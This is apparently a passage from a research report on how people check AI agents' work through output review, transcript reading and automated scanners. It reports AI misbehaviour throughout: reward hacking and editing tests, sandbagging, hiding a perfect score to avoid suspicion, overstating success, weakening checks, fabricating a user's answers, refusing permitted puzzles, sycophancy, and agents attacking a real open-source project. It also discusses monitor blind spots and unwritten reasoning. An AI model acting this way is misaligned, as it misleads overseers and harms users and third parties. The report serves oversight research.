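A more recent study used much larger models, but with an automatic grader instead of human reviewers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 depended on what the model expected the grader to reward. It tested versions of o3 saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training.

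To test this, they trained two copies of each version on invented memos, articles and other documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only with a certain editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

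| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. These results come from only one training run, and the tasks were short. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend.

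The experiment doesn't show that models learn the weaknesses of human readers. But if a person's approval were the reward, a model with this tendency might aim for whatever that person approves. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case more directly about inspection, from Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos model. The model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

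One precaution is to base the reward on thorough checks instead of quick approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models' wrong outputs misled reviewers far less often. A team that uses its readers' verdicts for training should keep some other readers' verdicts out of training. Otherwise, when the readers flag fewer outputs, the team can't tell whether the agent is making fewer mistakes or only fewer that these readers notice. The other readers should also check a few outputs thoroughly, since a fault that gets past one quick reader is likely to get past another.

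## Human verdicts on whole outputs compared with automatic scores

Some researchers have scored the same agent outputs both with software and by asking a person whether the work is usable. Outputs that pass the automatic tests but are rejected by the person show what human reading might add. No defects were planted in these outputs, so nobody knows beforehand which ones are faulty. A person may reject an output because it has a fault that the tests missed, because they would have preferred it done differently, or by mistake. Only rejections for real faults count towards the conditional catch rate.

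### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

The METR exercise that included the string function, for example, used 18 tasks that had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks, leaving out runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. Four of the 15 changes had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge.

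The table gives the share of changes with each of the five kinds of problem on the reviewers' list:

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar issues | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

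Apart from problems with the core function, changes that passed the tests had about as many problems as those that failed. Most of the problems the reviewers found were therefore ones the tests didn't measure, and they were mostly the maintainability problems that dominate ordinary code review. Only one of the four passing changes had a fault in what the code did. The reviewers estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the developers had needed for a whole task. The average for all 15 changes was 42 minutes.

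Four changes is a very small sample. If the projects would accept half of such changes, they would still reject all four one time in 16. The review was also strict, since a change passed only if it had no problems at all, and METR did not put any human-written changes through the same review. Both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

### Allowing for strict maintainers

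METR's 2026 study addressed several of these weaknesses. Its four maintainers, who came from three projects, reviewed 296 agent changes. These were attempts by five models to fix 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real programming problems with tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change, although they may sometimes have guessed.

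Because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted a model's solutions to 34% of the issues, its corrected score was

34% ÷ 68% = 50%

All the human changes passed the tests, so the test scores needed no correction. The models' test scores were on average 35 percentage points higher than their uncorrected scores from maintainers and 24 points higher than their corrected ones. About 11 of the 35 points therefore reflect the maintainers' strictness towards everyone's code.

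The correction assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept a share f of the bad ones, the share of good changes, g, follows from

34% = g × 68% + (1 − g) × f

With f at 10%, g is 41% instead of 50%. The correction also assumes that all 47 human changes deserved to pass. If some did not, the maintainers were less strict than they seemed, and the corrected scores are again too high. The scores could also be too low, because maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes and accepted them for that reason. With a sample of only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected score between 43% and 63%.

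The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable. They rated 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to mergeable, so many of the human changes they rejected needed only a little more work. When METR counted every change that met this 80% threshold as a pass, the models' corrected scores were still roughly half their test scores, so strictness about final details does not explain most of the gap.

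For each rejection, the maintainers gave the main reason as poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program or failure to solve the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more cases where its passing code did not properly solve the problem. These cases are the study's clearest examples of human review catching what the tests missed. Claude Opus 4 got few additional changes accepted, but many of its changes failed only on code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests.

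The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes across 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

METR had the maintainers record how long each review took, but its write-up does not report the times. The reviews may well have been brief, because the human changes in the sample altered only about 17 lines on average. Inspecting that many lines would take seven minutes at the speed Fagan recommended for inspection meetings, though a maintainer also has to read the issue and the surrounding code. The human changes in the 2025 exercise, by contrast, averaged more than 500 lines.

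The changes in the study were also mostly small, so its results may not apply to larger pieces of work. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, experienced engineers could complete around 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in under an hour. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the agents had only one attempt, while a human developer can revise a change after feedback.

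The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. METR estimated that maintainers' scores were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But when it included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12. The study therefore gives little idea of whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

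### Asking whether a client would accept the work

Nobody can write tests for a logo or an architectural drawing that are as thorough as those for code. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects from fields such as design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compared each piece of the agents' work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

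The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still look unprofessional. This is some evidence for holistic judgement, although they didn't publish a measured comparison of the two methods.

Each judgement took 11.4 minutes on average. Evaluators had a limit of about 20 minutes and could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. This is fairly close to a brief inspection of a whole output, except that the evaluators could compare it with the professional's finished work, which people checking an agent's output in practice usually don't have.

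The evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is almost no evidence that they could recognise acceptable work. The best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably, and two people who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time.

The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every acceptance, and two of them also judged a random comparison from each of 50 projects and found no wrongful rejections. With a sample of 50, the true rate of wrongful rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, which would mean that agents had completed about 8% of the projects instead of 2.5%.

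Many of the failures were also easy to spot. About 18% of the agents' deliverables had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A structured check could catch many of these, so the rejection rate doesn't show how much a person would add after such a check. Mazeika and colleagues expected better work to take longer to judge and evaluators to agree on it less often.

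The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the acceptance rate had risen to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 by July 2026. At that rate, chance agreement would be only 73%, so measuring agreement again would be much more informative.

The Center for AI Safety also built an automatic judge that opens both pieces of work in the appropriate software and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The developers set its threshold so that it accepted about as much of the older models' work as people had. It then accepted far too much from two newer models:

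| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, the judge accepted at least 28 of the 240 deliverables that people had rejected. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help compare them. But its acceptance rate is a poor estimate of how much of a new model's work is usable.

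In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. The agent delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. This problem was obvious in the 3D file but not visible in the picture. A person inspecting a whole output quickly should therefore open every file at least once, even if that leaves less time for the most polished one.

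### Comparing an agent's work with an expert's

Experts took much longer over their verdicts in another large study, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals from 44 occupations compared deliverables without being told who or what had produced them. On the 220 tasks they graded, an expert took 109 minutes on average to judge a task for the first time, while a person took 404 minutes to do the task.

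Such long reviews use up most of the time that an agent saves. GPT-5 finished a task about 90 times as fast as a person. But Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that having a professional review its work, and redo the task whenever the result isn't good enough, is only 1.12 times as fast as doing the task without AI. Based on their figures, cutting the review to 11 minutes would raise this to about 1.5 times if the shorter review were just as accurate, which they didn't test.

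Even with so much time, the experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues counted identical verdicts as full agreement and gave half a point when only one of two experts saw a tie. By this measure, agreement was 70.8%, compared with 50% for two people picking a winner at random. If one deliverable were always better and experts made independent mistakes, 70.8% agreement would mean that each expert is right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92% of the time. But some pairs are probably so close that neither choice is a mistake.

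An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers.

The experts' written reasons also showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, so the researchers told it to convert its documents to images and check them before finishing. The instruction eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five points.

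In the original GDPval results, the best model's work was at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. In updated results, the best model reached about 74%. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ranks models against each other on an adapted version of GDPval. In September 2026, it placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. At that gap, Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol, but the ratings don't measure how much of either model's work is usable.

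*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are clearly specified and mostly self-contained. This makes the reviewer's job easier, as well as the agent's. In ordinary work, a reviewer may also have to find out what the client wanted, and the answer may not be in any of the files.

### Faults, preferences and mistakes

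Patwardhan and colleagues also collected the most direct evidence of how bad rejected work is. They asked other experts in the same occupation to assess work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's.

| Second expert's verdict on the losing work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Bad or catastrophic | about 29% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the human's | about 48% |
| Better than the human's | about 23% |

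The second expert considered the work unfit for use in less than a third of these losses. About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, for example because the work gave a dangerous diagnosis or insulted a customer. Nearly half of the losing work was usable, and in almost a quarter of cases the second expert preferred it to the human's. The second expert could be wrong. They probably also knew the first expert had preferred the human's work, which may have made them reluctant to disagree.

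These proportions come from comparisons, in which a piece of work can lose without having anything wrong with it. A maintainer who rejects a change makes a stronger claim, so real faults are probably more common among maintainers' rejections. But the line between a fault and a preference can be unclear even in code. One task in METR's 2025 exercise was to write a function that performs an operation on each element of a list. The agent's function returned the list, while the human's returned nothing. The instructions didn't specify which was right, and the tests didn't check. METR didn't treat the difference as a fault, but a maintainer who wanted the function to match JavaScript's built-in version could reasonably treat it as one.

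A team can learn more from rejections if the reader has to show what is wrong, for example by giving an input that produces a wrong result or quoting the requirement the work fails to meet. If the reader can't do this, a second person could judge the same output without knowing the first verdict. The team should also mix in some work it has already checked thoroughly, as METR tried to do with merged changes, to measure how often its readers reject sound work.

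### Accepted and rejected changes in ordinary projects

Ordinary pull requests provide far more verdicts than these studies, including verdicts on newer agents, but the reasons behind them are harder to identify. Reviewers often know or suspect that an agent wrote the code, and this affects how they treat it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for an explanation, given that it had passed automated checks. For every kind of change, the reviewers who were less willing to accept it from an agent than from a person outnumbered those who were more willing. The difference was largest for changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, where 146 reviewers rated the agent's version lower and 21 rated it higher. The pattern was not reliably different among more experienced reviewers. These are survey answers, and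 asking an agent's user for an explanation may be sensible, but they show why METR was right to hide who wrote the code.

A project's rejection rate is a poor estimate of how many faults its reviewers catch, because maintainers also reject changes for other reasons. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed some changes because they refuse AI contributions on principle or because the code looked AI-generated. They closed most of the changes in the study without comment. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that, for both human and agent changes, characteristics of the person or account submitting the change were the strongest predictors of whether a project merged it. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026)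 examined 8,106 bug fixes involving agents and linked rejections to failed tests and incomplete fixes, but also to timing and the project's workflow.

Acceptance is also unreliable evidence. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of agents' changes to the structure of existing code. Many of the merged changes introduced warnings from Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style. Some also introduced warnings from a security scanner and were merged with no visible discussion of security. Not every warning indicates a real fault, but a reviewer who saw the warnings could have decided whether they mattered.

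The tests that come with a change can also give reviewers false reassurance. Among the merged performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured*, the accompanying tests passed on the unfixed code in 17 of 28 cases, so they could not show that the fix had made any difference. A reviewer can check for this without reading the whole change by running the new tests on the old code to see whether at least one fails.

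## Sampled reading of agent transcripts

A pull request shows only what an agent changed. The transcript shows how the agent arrived at the change, but most transcripts are too long for anyone to read them all. People therefore read a sample and use scanners, which are programs or language models that search all the transcripts for a particular feature.

### Six thousand attempts at hacking puzzles

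The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, shows how reading and scanning can be combined in *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025). It gave each of nine models ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity puzzles, which produced 6,390 transcripts. The agent had to attack or take apart a piece of software to find a secret string, called a flag, and enter it with a "submit" tool. It could make any number of guesses until it used up its text allowance.

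The institute calls one unnamed developer's models A1 to A4 and another's B1 to B5. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the puzzles at least once in ten attempts.

Staff first read some of the failed runs from ten puzzles. Models B4 and B5 sometimes refused the task outright. A1, B2 and B3 worked for a while and then gave up, often saying the puzzle was impossible or asking the user for help. B1 got stuck repeating itself, and A4 kept switching between approaches. Staff also saw odd habits, such as A1's emotional language. It began one message about giving up with "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection".

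Many of the transcripts had more than 10,000 words, which take about 40 minutes to read. At that length, reading all of them would take over 4,000 hours, so staff wrote programs to find out how common these problems were.

Most transcripts contained between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30% of B4's had around 800. In those, 95% of the model's messages were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually submitted as flags. B4 used the submit tool 60,000 times in 710 runs. It therefore did not try to solve the puzzle in at least 30% of its runs, so its score did not measure its ability.

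A puzzle counted as solved if B4 succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, so the effect of the refusals on the score depends on how they were spread across puzzles. Suppose B4 would solve a puzzle in 20% of runs when it tried. If it refused 30% of the time at random, its chance of solving the puzzle at least once would fall only from 89% to 78%. If it refused all ten times, the chance would be zero. The refusals may well have been concentrated on particular puzzles, because B4 hardly used its programming tools on seven of ten unsolved puzzles that staff examined more closely. The institute says B4 might have scored much higher without the refusals, but it did not test this.

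### What reading added to the scan

Staff got ideas of what to look for from reading transcripts, then used the programs to measure how common it was. They could not have estimated the 30% from their reading, because they had looked only at failures and had not chosen them by any fixed rule.

Reading was less clearly necessary for discovering B4's refusals. The cluster of very long transcripts would have stood out on a graph, although someone would still have had to open a few to explain it. Reading probably mattered more for the models that gave up gradually. Staff noticed that these models wrote long messages of resignation around the time they stopped using their tools. They then plotted message length and tool use for ten unsolved puzzles and found the same pattern. A program can easily count both, but staff thought to compare them because they had read the transcripts.

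Reading transcripts also helps to interpret the rates. A phrase search found an explicit refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts, but a language model that checked individual messages from a small set of puzzles found almost no refusals by B5. The search counted any transcript where the phrase appeared at least once, while the model's check measured the share of messages that were refusals. B5 may have refused once and then continued with the task, whereas B4 refused hundreds of times in a row. Reading a few of the flagged transcripts would show whether B5 did this.

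Checking 90 transcripts for one kind of statement with the language model cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 for each kind, so it is worth reading some transcripts first to decide which kinds to check for.

The institute criticised its own reading for having no fixed protocol. Readers did not systematically record whether, or how often, each feature appeared in each transcript. They also had no sampling rule that would have let them put statistical bounds on how common a feature was in the full set, and they had not settled what counted as an issue.

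A protocol could fix these problems while leaving readers free to notice anything. The team could decide in advance which transcripts to open and what to write down. Once readers had a list of oddities, they could go back through the same transcripts and mark which ones contained each.

### Choosing which transcripts to read

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give more detailed advice in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. Their team included staff from the institute, METR and other organisations that test agents. They suggest reading both passes and failures, and transcripts of different lengths. They also recommend looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly hit a limit, and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. To cover more transcripts, they suggest reading some in full and only the beginning and end of others. They acknowledge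 that much of this knowledge comes from informal experience, not from studies comparing strategies.

Their own example shows why someone should keep reading transcripts after the scanner is running. Agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity puzzles, and when the researchers read the low-scoring runs, they found that some agents had declined steps as "too dangerous". A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases, but further reading turned up refusals that used none of those words. The researchers then wrote definitions of several kinds of refusal for a language model to apply, and its labels matched a researcher's in 99% of 400 samples. While reviewing these results, they noticed that some agents gave up by claiming the task was unsolvable, so they widened one of the definitions. The 99% agreement was evidence that the scanner applied the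 definitions well, but the definitions could still be incomplete.

Reading only the transcripts of failed runs, as the institute did at first, can explain why a score is too low. But successful cheating is scored as a pass, so this method cannot reveal that a score is too high.

It also makes ordinary problems look like causes of failure. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine collections of tasks and had a language model search some of the transcripts for common problems. These are three of the results:

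| Tasks | Problem | Failed runs with the problem | Successful runs with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific programming | Error in using a tool | 98% | 100% |
| Web research | Broke an instruction | 67% | 45% |
| Reproducing research papers | Obstacle in the test environment, such as missing software | 40% | 11% |

Nearly every failed programming run had a tool error, but tool errors were just as common in the successful runs, which here include partial successes. Someone who read only the failed runs might blame the errors for the failures. The obstacles in the last row are a more plausible cause, although harder tasks might also have had more of them.

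Sometimes the task itself is faulty. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues examined 50 airline customer service tasks from a widely used test (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026). They began with tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. A language model then judged whether the agents' answers should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading.

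Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the share that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Agents had solved less than 2% of those tasks this consistently, so removing 25 tasks that were merely very hard would have raised the score just as much. The increase is therefore not good evidence that the tasks were faulty, and that claim depends on the checks by hand.

### Searching for misbehaviour

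Most runs contain no serious misbehaviour, so a small random sample is an inefficient way to find it. To find known examples for testing its scanners, METR looked for unusual scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "hack", used some automatic classification and drew on labels that people had given to earlier runs. The resulting dataset, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts, 2025), contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models. A person reviewed every suspected case of reward hacking before it went into the dataset.

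This produced 103 natural examples of reward hacking, 32 of the agent giving up with plenty of its allowance left, and a few dozen of other behaviour, such as writing known answers directly into the code. METR looked for natural cases of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) but found none, so it instructed models to behave in such ways and added 1,505 of these runs.

As METR points out, these counts do not show how common the behaviour is, because people searched where they expected to find it. The searches may also have missed many cases. METR labelled another 8,229 runs harmless without checking them thoroughly, and it expected about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That would be roughly 490 runs, nearly three times the 171 natural examples that reviewers had confirmed. Some of the errors may be trivial, but this kind of search could easily miss a cheating run that earns an ordinary score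 and contains none of the search words.

*Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025) reports how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used a language model to search its own transcripts for cheating. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it goes against what the evaluator intended, even if the agent broke no explicit rule. Reviewers therefore don't have to decide what the agent understood, but they still have to judge what the evaluator intended.

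People confirmed every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported. On 498 programming tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the problem, and o3 passed two after looking up a later version of the code. Five tasks change a score on that set by only one percentage point, but CAISI also used a set of 15 tasks, where each task was worth almost seven points and several models exploited the same loopholes. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. CAISI warns that its scanner may have missed some cases.

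All these runs were tests. In another study, researchers looked at coding sessions from ordinary use. They read individual sessions, chose two behaviours to measure, and then used a language model to scan 8,600 sessions, some from a public collection and some from their own work. One behaviour was overstating success, such as saying tests had passed when the agent had not run them. The other was weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. In the public collection, 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case of overstating success, and 1.9% contained a severe case of weakening a check.

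To check the scanner, the researchers ran it on 100 random sessions, read cases it had flagged as severe, and compared its labels with a small set of their own. They then revised its instructions and repeated the process. They used a second language model to generate arguments against each severe flag, and people reviewed the cases where the two models gave different verdicts. Most of this work was meant to remove false alarms. The researchers did not publish an estimate of how many severe cases the scanner missed, so the true rates could be higher.

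The rates also depend heavily on who is in the sample. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. A low rate elsewhere may therefore only mean that there were few checks to weaken.

Kapoor and colleagues did a similarly one-sided check of their scanner, in which people read 116 transcripts it had flagged and agreed with about 93% of the flags. The researchers did not measure how many faults the scanner missed, because that would have meant searching long transcripts for problems that might not be there. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some unflagged transcripts anyway, which also lets researchers correct the scanner's reported fault rate for its errors.

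### Transcript or finished output

A reader with ten minutes usually has to choose between the transcript and the finished output. Each shows some faults that the other hides:

| Fault | Visible in the transcript? | Visible in the finished output? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copied an existing solution | Yes | Rarely |
| The agent tried to cheat and failed | Yes | Usually not |
| The agent refused to try | Yes | Often looks like an ordinary failure |
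| The agent reported a test it never ran | Yes | Not without repeating the test |
| The code disables a safety check instead of fixing the bug | Yes | Yes |
| A picture or page looks wrong | Often not | Yes |
| The code is repetitive or badly organised | Only in pieces | Yes |
| The agent overlooked a better source | Only if the reader knows of it | Only if the reader knows of it |

Failed cheating attempts leave the least trace in the finished work. Some agents that CAISI tested edited the tests that would grade them, but the scoring system restored the original tests before grading, so the edits did not affect the score. Someone reading the transcript would see the attempt, which matters if the agent later works somewhere without that protection.

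A transcript can also show that two failures with the same score are very different. In the airline tasks, an agent that declines to book a flight and one that books it with the wrong credit card can both score zero. Kapoor and colleagues found several purchases with the wrong payment method, including one that the agent could not reverse.

But suspicious behaviour in a transcript does not always affect the result. In eight web research runs, Kapoor and colleagues found that the agent had come across the official answer online. In at least two of those runs, it kept working without using the answer. Someone who stopped reading those transcripts when the answer appeared would have wrongly concluded that the agent had cheated.

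In one case from the coding sessions, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature, but the tool for asking questions was broken and all 16 answers came back blank. The agent made up answers and saved them in a document as the user's decisions. The document looked fine, but the blank answers were easy to see in the transcript. The user noticed the problem without reading the transcript because they knew nobody had asked them any questions, but a colleague reviewing the document would not have known that.

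None of these studies had one group read transcripts and another read the finished outputs of the same runs, so they do not show which kind of reading finds more faults per hour. A reader deciding whether to accept a piece of work could sensibly start with the output, because that is what people will use, and then search the transcript for the source of its most important claim. This is quicker than reading the transcript from the beginning, and it may help readers avoid the mistake in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments, where people trusted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable.

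The transcript is probably the better place to start looking for new problems, and it helps to read one early. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing an agent from a benchmark's official code before an automatic search revealed that the agent's instructions included some of the test questions. A person could have discovered this by reading a single transcript beforehand, if they had recognised the questions.

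### When the transcript is too long

Reading a whole transcript is still practical in *Seven simple steps*, but not for some newer agents. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which an agent had to turn a machine learning research question into a finished paper. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. This is very roughly ten million words, which would take about 650 hours to read. The main agent delegated most of the work to other agents, which generated 89% of the text. Even the remaining 11% would take about 70 hours to read.

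A five-minute look at such a transcript covers about one part in 8,000, and reading only the beginning and end would miss nearly all the delegated work. The finished paper is short enough to read, but it may contain invented data or citations that a reader wouldn't notice. Pilditch and colleagues therefore built a tool that divides a run into phases, labels them with a language model and links each label to the original text. For this run, the labels showed a lot of routine operations and writing but little sustained work on developing hypotheses. This gap would be hard to see in the paper. It is also hard for a person to confirm, because they would have to check the rest of the transcript for work the labels missed.

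Labels can also mislead a reader when an agent delegates work, because the tool classifies each helper agent by the instructions it received, which may differ from what it did. A reader should open at least a few of the helpers' transcripts, especially where an important result came from a helper.

### When the reasoning is missing

A transcript may also leave out the agent's reasoning. Only 4,426 of MALT's 10,919 transcripts include it. METR found that scanners needed the reasoning to detect sandbagging reliably, but that it made little difference for reward hacking. An agent that cheats usually leaves evidence in its code, but one that deliberately does badly can produce the same output as one that lacks the ability.

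People would probably face the same difficulty, although METR tested only scanners. The experiment may also overstate how useful the reasoning would be in practice. METR had told the models to sandbag, and many of them wrote openly in their reasoning that they were doing so. A model that sandbagged without being told to might be less explicit. METR also notes that some sandbagging probably cannot be detected from a transcript.

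This limit matters more with newer models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. It concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If that continues, more capable models will be able to leave more of their reasoning out of the transcript.

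The transcript will still contain the agent's tool calls and their results, so a reader can find a copied solution or a test that the agent never ran. It will be harder to judge why the agent did something, such as whether it gave up because it couldn't do the task. When an agent gives up unexpectedly, running the same task again with different instructions may then be more informative than rereading the transcript.

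## Incidents in which people noticed a problem or failed to

Incident reports describe checks made outside experiments, when nobody knows in advance whether there is a fault to find. The most useful reports record which check produced a warning and how people responded to it.

### The GPT-4o update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model tried to please users, even by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or encouraging impulsive decisions. This case involved chat rather than long tasks, but it is a rare documented one in which people's overall impression of a model conflicted with the structured checks.

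OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made before the release. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

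OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests used the same kind of rating as one of their measures. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both. OpenAI's release process also had no evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

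Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI came to a similar conclusion. It promised to give vibe checks more weight in the final decision and to block releases because of them even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process.

However, OpenAI did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 40% of the sound ones. Fewer than one in five of their warnings would be right. Such a warning is a weak reason to cancel an update but a good reason to delay it for a few days. During a delay, testers could have picked out the conversations that felt off, and colleagues could have looked for what those conversations had in common. If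 someone had recognised the flattery, they could then have measured it.

### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well agents could solve cybersecurity challenges. It had given them internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI has found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

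The activity began on 25 July, but nobody at AISI noticed until the morning of 28 July, when general network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Within minutes, staff began reviewing what the agent had done, and they found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, they searched all 122 runs with software and had experts read transcripts, which showed how far the problem extended.

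Reading the transcripts therefore showed what had caused the alarm, but it was not how the problem was first noticed. Routinely reading a sample might have found the problem earlier, since ten transcripts chosen at random from the 122 would have a 59% chance of including at least one affected run. But someone would have had to read them during those three days and recognise that the people and organisations in them were real.

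Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, thought the experiment was reasonable but said purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. A week before the alert, AISI had reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

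People outside AISI stopped the malicious code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the project's maintainer about it. Replies in the online discussion contradicted him, and he began to doubt himself, not realising that an agent had written them. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

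The student's first judgement was correct, but he might have abandoned it if he had reread the code without testing it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, too, people usually caught a hidden defect by running a test that exposed it. A reviewer who gets a confident explanation from an agent should test the code before withdrawing an objection.

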